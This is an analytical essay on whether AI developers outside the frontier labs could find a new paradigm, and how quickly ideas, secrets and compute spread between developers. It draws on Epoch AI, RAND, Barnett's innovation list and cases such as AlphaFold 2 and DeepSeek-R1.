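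The last route is to test many proposals at once and keep whatever works. In 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect tried this on a small scale by having AI agents work on the training contest that produced Muon. The agents did about 10,000 training runs. They were very good at searching for better optimizers, tuning settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas. They needed human contestants' latest records to keep improving.

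That weakness matters less when a lab is trying to catch up with an outsider, because the lab already has the idea and needs to make it work. The contest involved a small model, though, and what works there may not work at the frontier. Epoch AI notes that most of the compute AI labs pay for already goes on experiments, so a large lab can repeat this kind of search on models too large for most outsiders to afford.

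### Alexander's argument about a stall

Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the strongest case that large labs would take over a new approach. It argues that if language models stall, the labs will spend a few months trying existing proposals on the computing clusters they already have. Alexander bases this on past cases in which new paradigms proved useful once extra compute had stopped improving an older method's results, and expects progress to resume from about where it left off.

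How quickly large labs could adopt a replacement for language models depends on how different it is. Alexander compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and asks how far back the replacement's branch would split from that of language models. Alexander expects it to keep neural networks, and probably deep learning too. Even among prominent critics of language models, Yann LeCun expects the first human-level systems to use deep learning without being language models, and Gary Marcus expects them to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. A design that shared this much with language models could run on much the same chips, and the labs could reuse much of their data and engineering.

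Radical Ventures describes neolabs working on models that predict how an environment will change, models that keep learning after release, and models that write whole blocks of text at once. If progress on language models stalled, the frontier labs would already have these alternatives to build on.

But neolabs may own some of the best proposals. A large lab can read a neolab's papers but not its unpublished results, which it would need to decide which approach to back. It would then have to hire the neolab's researchers, buy the company or repeat the work, which would probably prolong the few months of confusion Alexander describes.

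A larger gap in the argument is that it only covers what happens after language models stop improving. A small company could find a much better approach while language models are still improving every few months. By Alexander's own reasoning, this is when the large labs have the least reason to look for one. They would then be responding to the outsider's success instead of to a stall of their own, and would start from behind.

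### Ideas the labs passed over

The lack of an impressive result tends to hold large labs back from taking up an outside idea. In the slowest cases, neural networks and diffusion models, most of the delay came before anybody had produced such a result, and large companies moved quickly afterwards.

Large labs' quick uptake of outside ideas helps most when an idea's early successes are harmless but convincing. If the first impressive result is a better image classifier, a lab that copies it five months later has lost very little, but the same delay may be too long if that first result is itself a dangerous system.

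Ignoring most new ideas is still sensible, because most of them disappoint. In 2021 EleutherAI noted that, despite the huge number of papers claiming to improve the transformer, "very few approaches generalize well across codebases and tasks". Some methods look better only because researchers compared them with a badly tuned alternative. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, a 2025 comparison, found that tuning just the learning rate of an ordinary AdamW setup made a real difference.

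In the same comparison, the best optimizer depended on how much data each model was trained on. Muon did well with little data per parameter, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times the standard ratio or more. The standard ratio, about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, makes the best use of a given amount of training compute. Developers often go far beyond it because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The smallest version of LLaMA, for instance, was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter. Moonshot measured its twofold saving at the compute-optimal ratio, so a lab that uses a different ratio could reasonably expect a different result and run its own tests before adopting Muon.

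Attempts to replace standard attention show that an idea can work in theory and still fail to spread. Many researchers proposed approximations that need far less arithmetic on long texts. *FlashAttention* explains that these methods focused on cutting the number of operations and tended to ignore the time a chip spends moving data in and out of memory, so they did not always run faster. EleutherAI tried rotary embeddings in one such design, Performer, and got a large improvement, but it still performed worse than standard attention.

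*Not All Attention Is Equal* notes that FlashAttention lets exact attention run at speeds competitive with approximate methods, which removed much of the reason to accept an approximation. State-space models faced the same problem, because each time engineers improve the existing design, a new one has to be better still to justify switching.

Large labs have other reasons to keep their current methods. Epoch AI argues that a failed experiment costs more when training runs are many times larger, so frontier labs may stick to recipes they trust while companies with less compute take risks. A lab can reduce this cost by testing an idea on small models first, but the results can mislead. Some methods lose their advantage as models grow, while the transformer's advantage grew with compute, so a lab that judged it by a small test would have underestimated it.

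The large labs still innovate. OpenAI and Google developed large language models and reasoning models, and Epoch AI concludes that the companies with the most compute probably innovate at least as fast as the rest. These companies also gain the most from an idea whose benefits increase with scale, so they have a strong incentive to adopt it once they believe in it. They are most likely to be slow to adopt an idea that requires abandoning a working system, gives unremarkable results in small experiments and has not yet produced a successful model. A new paradigm could easily have all three problems at first.

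### What the dates leave out

The "first known use" of an idea can be much later than its first use. Google may have tried rotary embeddings in internal models well before PaLM, and OpenAI may have adopted FlashAttention within weeks without telling anybody. For any idea that a closed lab did take up, the dates in the table therefore give the longest the industry could have taken to adopt it. They don't show whether a particular lab, such as Anthropic, ever used the idea.

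A second gap is that the table contains only ideas that companies eventually adopted, which makes large labs' uptake of outside ideas look more reliable than it may be. If outsiders had published thirty equally valuable methods, and large labs had used three within a year and overlooked the other twenty-seven, the three successes would look the same as they do now. Barnett's list has the same limitation, since it includes only methods that two developers chose to use.

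Overlooked ideas are hard to count, because an idea usually proves its value when somebody builds something with it. In 2005, neural networks would have looked like a failed proposal. The record therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that large developers can put an outside idea to use in about a year or less once it has visibly worked in a language model, if it fits the existing design. The evidence is much weaker for ideas that would replace language models, because none has done so since the industry reached its present size.

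### If the outsider keeps the idea secret

Everything in the table was public from the start. Secrecy would close off the easiest way to copy an outsider's idea, but it would not necessarily protect the outsider for long. A product on sale gives other developers strong evidence of what is possible, and they can then put more effort into finding out how to do it. Epoch AI gives two examples in which others followed a large lab's discovery. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies matched the approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

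A large lab trying to catch up with a secretive startup would have more money and chips than those academics did. But the developers who reconstructed o1 already had language models to build on, and a lab trying to reproduce a new paradigm might have less to start from.

The outsider's lead would be the time it keeps a working system secret, plus the time its rivals then need to work out the method and train their own version. For illustration, if rivals needed seven months to work out the method and three months to train, an outsider that released its system at once would lead by ten months. If it first used the system privately for a year, it would lead by 22 months. Faster copying by rivals would not shorten the period of secrecy.

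Some companies could keep quiet for that long. Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever in 2024, was valued at $32 billion within about a year without publishing a roadmap, according to Radical Ventures. A company can raise a lot of money on its founders' reputation while showing outsiders almost nothing, so rivals may not know it has an idea worth pursuing. They could still try to hire its staff or buy the company, and the suppliers and investors it needs to get chips might learn something. A state programme could block more of these routes, since no lab can buy it and its researchers may not be free to leave.

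Secrecy has one advantage for everyone else, because an idea that large labs cannot read about is also out of reach of careless developers.

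## Do ideas spread more easily than computing power?

An AI company can secure its chips and, with more effort, its trained models. Methods are harder to protect because they take up so little space. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the attention formula behind the transformer fits on one line. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on their July 2026 RAND report thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

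### Where a method is kept

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine a method its researchers use every day this way. The method ends up in source code, design documents, chat messages, experimental systems and slides for executives. Everyone who worked on it also remembers some of it, including people who have since left.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND say that how hard an insight is to protect depends on how complicated it is, how many employees need it for their work, where they record it, and whether outsiders can detect it in the finished product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a tuning trick that may take only a few sentences to explain. Anyone can see that a reasoning model works through a problem before answering, but some training tricks leave no visible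 trace. The RAND team found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so a lab's best ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal.

Stolen weights are useful immediately, because the thief can run the model. Someone who steals a method still needs compute, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every model they build. A thief without those resources could sell the method to a developer that has them.

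### How methods get out

The RAND report lists 44 ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight come from RAND's 2024 study of model weight theft. The six additions include getting information from former employees, drawing it out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. These six matter more for insights than for weights because a person can't memorise 350 gigabytes of weights.

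Twenty experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, judged which attacks were feasible for five classes of attacker, ranging from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to a state operation with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The experts worried most about people, including those who are bribed or blackmailed, planted job applicants, and employees who talk too freely at conferences. They thought even the amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. A company's own AI tools are a newer risk, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show researchers material from projects they aren't supposed to see.

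These are expert judgements, not a count of real thefts. Most of the participants specialised in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so they were better placed to judge how secrets leak than which AI secrets would be worth stealing.

### Why protection might still work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless think companies can do a lot to protect their methods. Many of the easiest attacks rely on carelessness that ordinary security can fix. The first two of the report's five security levels are mostly measures such as encrypting devices, limiting who can open which files, and removing access when people leave. Many AI developers probably do most of this already.

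The main defence at higher levels is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the third level, a company sets up formal compartments, bans personal devices from AI research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

To protect against the most capable states, staff with security clearances would work in isolated, shielded buildings, with no remote work, restrictions on travel and possibly living quarters on site. Such facilities can take years to build. Even then, the report says only that this level of security "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by those states. The experts mostly agreed on the cheaper measures but disagreed about whether the strictest were justified, particularly since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

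This advice is for companies that want to keep secrets. A university group that made a breakthrough would have few of these protections and would normally want to publish. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic slows the spread of ideas from frontier labs to other developers, but it does not contain a method that someone invents elsewhere.

### What inside knowledge is worth

*How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to estimate how useful the labs' private information is. In it, Buck imagines choosing between a job at a frontier lab, with access to that information, and a crystal ball that shows what a well-connected outsider will know some months from now, including published work and rumours. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

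Buck reached this figure by considering what insiders know about safety work, new models' abilities, and algorithms, then making an overall judgement. Lab employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer, but this was not a formal survey.

Algorithms came last in importance. Buck argues that the closed labs cannot have many powerful secrets, because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. He acknowledges in a footnote that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Developers of open-weight models have probably trained them partly on the outputs of stronger models, so their methods may be further behind than their models are.

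Buck's figure of 2.5 months is an estimate of how much the information would help someone trying to make AI go well, not of how long a rival would need to copy a secret. A trick that halved the cost of training might barely change that estimate but help a competitor a great deal. Some secrets also lasted much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months.

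Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition pushed companies to release models quickly, and then to grow if one company pulled far ahead. There are signs that it may be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies doubt their unreleased models are safe to release. If the companies keep such models to themselves, outsiders will take longer to learn what is possible.

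OpenAI provided another test in November 2026, when it published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted unseen text after pre-training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that progress on this measure had become about seven times faster from around February, so outsiders got the numbers about nine months after the change began. But a forum user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that the jump mostly fitted what people already knew. OpenAI was widely understood to have struggled with larger pre-training runs for two years, and around March its president, Greg Brockman, had described a new model as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, outsiders already knew the main news before OpenAI published the measurements.

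### Reproducing AlphaFold 2

How quickly others have copied a breakthrough is better evidence than a guess about inside knowledge. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did remarkably well at CASP14, a contest in predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes from their amino acid sequences. DeepMind described the main ideas at the contest's conference but had not yet published the full method.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), a team led from the University of Washington, tried to find out whether a group outside a leading AI company could match it. Their paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, describes five features that DeepMind had disclosed. These included passing information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts, and training the whole system together, from the sequence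 to the final shape.

The researchers still had to work out how to connect the pieces, and they tried many designs. Their first good version used two streams of information, as AlphaFold 2 did. They then added a third stream for the protein's three-dimensional coordinates, which improved the results further. They published the system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method.

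RoseTTAFold came close to matching AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average score on the contest proteins at about 80 percent, and AlphaFold 2's at about 90 percent, on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. Hardware is one possible reason for the gap. The academics' chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so the team used pieces totaling 260 amino acids. DeepMind had also reported spending days of computation on single predictions, whereas RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one graphics chip, after an initial search of about an hour and a half.

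The Washington group that copied the method had come second at CASP14 and had spent years on the problem. Its success shows that a strong rival can rebuild a method from an outline, but a less experienced group might have taken much longer. The team then gave its method away, so later users did not need the same expertise.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The ideas behind OpenAI's reasoning models spread even faster. According to Buck, an early form of the work, known outside the company as Q*, existed by November 2023. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning, but it was initially secretive about how the training worked.

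DeepSeek already had much of what it needed to build a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. It had developed GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and in December 2024 it published details of V3, a strong language model that it could train with this method. The paper on its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, is dated 22 January 2025, four months after o1's release. R1 was competitive with leading American models on several tests. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

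OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek was therefore at least fourteen months, and secrecy before o1's release accounted for ten of them. DeepSeek published a rival four months after the release, and it may have started work before o1 appeared. A lab with more resources might have been faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had its own version working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

DeepSeek then made further copying easier by releasing R1's weights along with the paper. It also used about 800,000 example answers to teach R1's style of reasoning to smaller existing models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. Several other Chinese companies released open-weight models afterwards, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

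Public methods such as rotary embeddings and FlashAttention spread no faster than the method behind o1, even though anyone could read how they worked. One explanation is that competitors couldn't ignore a success as obvious as o1, while a paper is easier to overlook among thousands of others.

### Why it helps to know that something works

Knowing that a result is possible can help others reproduce it, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. Runners had failed to break four minutes for years, but after Roger Bannister did it in 1954, others soon followed. In AI research, a failed experiment may mean that the idea is wrong or only that the researchers set the experiment up badly. Proof that somebody has succeeded makes the second explanation more likely, so trying again and spending more money becomes worthwhile.

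Knowing which research direction succeeded also saves a rival from exploring the others. Suppose exactly one of ten directions works, and a lab tries them in random order. It will need 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one. A competitor that knows which one worked can put all its effort there, even if it knows nothing about the details.

Working out the details of a known idea can still be expensive. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for V3's final training run, but that figure left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying removed the need for trial and error.

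Training data also tends to stay private. Even companies that release their models' weights often do not disclose the mixture of data they used. Each developer of a reasoning model also has to build or buy a large collection of practice tasks and software to check the results. Recognising why a training run has gone wrong is a practical skill that researchers can take to a new employer but can't easily put in a paper.

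Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of this know-how stays inside companies. They took 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and modelled each one's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning as

score = compute + release period + developer + remainder

with the score and compute on suitable mathematical scales. If every good method spread at once, the developer's name would make no difference after accounting for compute and date. In fact it made a large one. The most efficient developer, Microsoft, got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from about 60 times more. Over the same period, the progress that all developers shared was worth only a factor of 7.5.

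This is good evidence that some advantages don't spread quickly, but not all of them are secret methods. The developer's effect also includes better data and training on the outputs of stronger models. DeepSeek, which is famous for its efficiency, had only a 2.3-fold advantage over small developers. Among models from the same company, the more efficient ones got about 41 times as much from their compute as the less efficient ones. Some of that gap reflects specialised models, but it also suggests that a company can't always repeat its own successes.

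Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, avoids part of the problem because the copier doesn't need to know how the original developer built the stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. But small models capture less of the original's ability, and a lab can cut off the supply of outputs by not selling access to its best model. Whether distillation and copied methods can make up for a large shortage of compute is a separate question.

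### How much the labs still publish

Ideas spread most easily from the frontier labs when the labs disclose their methods, and the recent entries in Barnett's list suggest that they now disclose fewer. It is hard to say exactly how much they have held back since 2024, because outsiders can't count unpublished discoveries.

A study led by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis gives a partial picture. 许 (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that the study covered 317 AI companies that were privately owned and worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper. OpenAI's papers received almost 40 percent of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

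These figures somewhat overstate how little AI companies publish. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, where many of these companies now announce their work, and many employees aren't researchers. It also combines all the years, so it can't show a change since 2024. But AI companies have a clear incentive not to publish. A drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas Google patented parts of the transformer and, according to one researcher quoted in the article, nobody has paid for it.

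Companies also try to control what others reveal about them. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict what independent testers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

The labs have recently become more open about their rate of progress. When OpenAI released its pre-training figures, its chief scientist acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic responded two weeks later with its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Rivals can learn from such figures that large improvements are available, but not how to achieve them.

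When frontier labs publish less, their ideas probably spread more slowly to careful and careless developers alike, but this has less effect on ideas from outside those labs. Moonshot, DeepSeek and universities still publish detailed methods, which the large labs can read while publishing little themselves. Proposals to restrict publication would have to deal with this imbalance.

### Why compute moves more slowly

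When one developer tells another about a method, both can use it at the same time. But a chip can do only one developer's work at a time, and someone has to make, buy, house and power it. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

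Governments can also control chips in ways that don't work for ideas. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, whose own chip industry is behind. Chinese companies can partly get around this by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services abroad, but both take money and arrangements that somebody might detect. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI released o1, but in April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in compute between American and Chinese developers was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

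## How much computing power does it take to find and use a breakthrough?

Researchers need compute for the experiments that show a new idea works, and a developer then needs more to train a powerful model with it. The experiments have often taken little compute. If both stages took as much as a frontier training run, only large labs could make breakthroughs, and the worry about outsiders would mostly disappear.

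### What the original experiments used

Barnett compiled the list of 36 innovations, most of them from outside the safety-focused labs, mainly to find out how much compute the inventors had used. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper. Barnett also recorded the hardware capacity, or how many operations per second the inventors' chips could perform. A researcher can reach a large compute total by running a few chips for months, but some methods can't be tested without many chips at once.

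The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might reach 40 percent of that in real training, so a single chip could now repeat all of them in a little over a day. At $3 an hour, renting the chip would cost less than $100. The experiments for AdamW took about half as much compute as those for the transformer, rotary embeddings a little over twice as much, and FlashAttention about 15 times as much.

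Small groups could not have developed some of the nine innovations that took a negligible number of operations. Most of the nine are ways of spreading a model across many chips, which a researcher can test in a few training steps but only with access to the chips. Nvidia developed one such method using hardware with the capacity of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed if a government had limited their compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have excluded only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100 chips, which fit in one server. Barnett concludes that such caps alone would probably not dramatically slow the improvement of methods, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

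However, the recent innovations took much more compute than the early ones. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. The eight innovations from 2024 took a median of about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, some 3,000 times as much as the transformer, and the GPT-2 cap would have excluded at least seven of them. At $3 an hour, the median would cost about $250,000. Barnett's trend reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would cost about $2 million at the same price.

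Most graduate students couldn't afford these sums, but a funded startup could. The ideas may also have needed less than this. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, and companies with large clusters tend to test their ideas on large models, whether or not a smaller test would have been enough.

### Why the real costs are higher

Barnett's totals cover only the experiments that appear in the papers, and researchers rarely publish their failures. AlexNet's final run took a week but followed a year of retraining, so it may have used only about a fiftieth of the project's computing. The computing needed to find a breakthrough also includes other groups' failed attempts. If twenty groups each try a different replacement for attention and one succeeds, the field has used about twenty times as much computing as the successful group.

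Somebody also has to check that an idea still works in a large model, as Moonshot did for Muon. Barnett's approach would count only the original research. An inventor can leave the later tests to somebody else, but until someone runs them, nobody knows whether the idea is a breakthrough or only helps small models.

Barnett points out, however, that the totals are what researchers used, not the least they could have used, and that people with fewer chips would have run smaller experiments and abandoned the bad ones sooner.

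Even a large correction would leave some ideas within an outsider's reach. If the true cost were a hundred times the published figure, the transformer would have required less than $10,000 of computing at today's prices, and the median innovation from 2024 about $25 million. Whether outsiders can afford to find the next paradigm therefore depends heavily on which of these it is closer to in cost, and its inventors may not know that in advance.

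### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers measure the value of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, though people often quote it as a single number. If an old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) is the gain. For example, if the gain is 10 at 10²² FLOP, the new method needs only 10²¹ FLOP.

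The function matters because some methods save proportionally more in larger training runs. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and part of it is unavoidable because text is never perfectly predictable. The rest tends to fall as a power of compute, *C*. Suppose it is *a*/*C*ᵅ for the old method and *b*/*C*ᵝ for the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows the gain is proportional to *C* raised to the power 1 − *α*/*β*. If the exponents are the same, the gain is the same at every scale. If *α* is four-fifths of *β*, the gain grows about 2.5-fold each time *C* grows a hundredfold.

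Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one word at a time while updating a running memory, and it was the leading design for language before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team also removed four later improvements from the transformer, including rotary embeddings, which made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size.

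The other change whose value grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided their compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Following the earlier advice made little difference in small runs but wasted a lot of compute in large ones. DeepMind's experiments also took a lot of compute, about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate.

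Gundlach and colleagues then extended their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a gain of 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else they included, for a combined gain of roughly 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88 percent of the total.

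The pattern is more convincing than the exact numbers. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it at the standard ratio of data to parameters would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the trend by a factor of about 100,000 in compute. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to tune transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. However, when the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

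If this is right, published ideas have helped large developers such as the frontier labs much more than small outsiders, even when both read the same papers. At around 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods are estimated to have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, which is less than chips improved.

Researchers who can run only small experiments can also fail to recognize a good idea of their own. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word, might save 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A student who saw only the smaller saving would have little reason to think the design important. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even do worse than existing ones until models are large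 enough. The transformer, however, beat its rivals in experiments that a single chip could now repeat.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm to replace language models, reaches a similar view of past progress. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy. For $73 in computing, it trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019.

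That is a saving of about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes roughly guesses that chips became six times cheaper for the same work, data became eight times as effective, learning algorithms became five times as efficient, and fitting the software to the hardware gave another 2.5-fold saving. Public data and better chips, which outsiders can get without a breakthrough, may therefore account for much of the fall in the cost of catching up.

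### How much compute decides who leads

Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models and found large differences in efficiency between companies, but they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Between the first and last parts of their data, the compute behind the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold improvement from methods that all developers shared. With everything else equal, ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a model that got half the questions right would then get about 69 percent right.

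Methods mattered much more further from the frontier. The least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold counting small developers. Compute largely determined who reached a new level first, and better methods and data then let others reach it with much less compute.

The study's data end in March 2025, and it estimates compute from model size and the amount of training text, which leaves out much of the compute that goes into a reasoning model. More fundamentally, the sample consists of large language models, nearly all of them transformers. It can show how much developers gained from improving one kind of system but not how much they would gain from replacing it, just as no one could have predicted the transformer from a similar study of LSTMs in 2016.

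In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute could keep up. It found that the answer depends on whether a method helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both become ten times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect smaller labs to invent methods faster, and each side can copy the other's.

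Distillation is the technique most likely to help poorer labs more than richer ones, because a poorer lab can learn from a model it could not have afforded to train. The evidence on how much compute this saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. OpenAI's smaller models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute but not close it.

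The saving can be much larger for a single skill. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, the smaller models matched the mathematics scores of models that had used orders of magnitude more compute in pre-training. On a test of graduate-level science, the saving was only several-fold. A careless developer who wanted only one dangerous ability might therefore need less compute than the general comparison suggests. But distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it is mostly a way to catch up, and an outsider would need an idea of its own to overtake the frontier.

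### A leader with a hundred times the compute

Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of compute and an outsider has one. The outsider finds a better method and keeps it secret for a while. The outsider's effective compute is the amount the old method would need to match its results, which is one unit multiplied by the new method's efficiency gain.

| Gain from the new method | Outsider's effective compute | Leader's compute | Before the leader copies it | After the leader copies it |
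|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 | 100 | Outsider is 10 times behind | Outsider is 100 times behind |
| 100-fold | 100 | 100 | Level | Outsider is 100 times behind |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000 | 100 | Outsider is 10 times ahead | Outsider is 100 times behind |

The outsider takes the lead only if the gain is larger than the gap in compute, and keeps it only until the leader copies the method. The last column assumes that the gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with scale, the outsider ends up further behind after the leader copies the method than it was before the breakthrough. With the exponents in the earlier illustration, where *α* is four-fifths of *β*, a leader with 100 times the compute would end up about 316 times ahead in effective compute (100^1.25 ≈ 316).

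Few known ideas are large enough to overcome a hundredfold gap in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. They put the transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. That gain would have been slightly too small for an outsider to overtake a leader with a hundred times its compute.

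The estimated 352-fold gain would have been more than enough at 2023 levels. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP costs under $30,000 at $3 per chip-hour, so outsiders can afford runs at the scale where a second idea like the transformer might yield a gain this large. But that idea would have to beat the transformer by as much as the transformer beat the LSTM, and thousands of engineers have spent years refining the transformer.

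How large a breakthrough an outsider needs depends just as much on who the outsider is. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a gain as large as the one from reasoning models. Meta's AI lab, which has nearly as much compute as Anthropic, could pull ahead with a fairly ordinary improvement. A startup with a thousandth of the leader's compute would need an advance with no precedent in language modelling, such as the method discussed by Byrnes and others that might run on a single consumer chip.

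Even if the outsider gains an advantage in training, it still has only a hundredth of the leader's chips to run its model on. Unless the new method greatly reduces the compute needed to run models, the outsider can serve fewer customers and use fewer copies of its model for research. It also has to save some of its compute for experiments.

### Smaller training runs than people thought

The gap in computing power between an outsider and a frontier lab depends on whether one compares single training runs or whole companies. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). These included some models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.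 If Anthropic had kept to the fivefold annual growth of earlier years, its models would have been well past 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million at $3 per chip-hour. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so one such run equals about 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for things like serving customers and running experiments. A well-financed startup could afford the final run, but would struggle to afford the research that made it so efficient.

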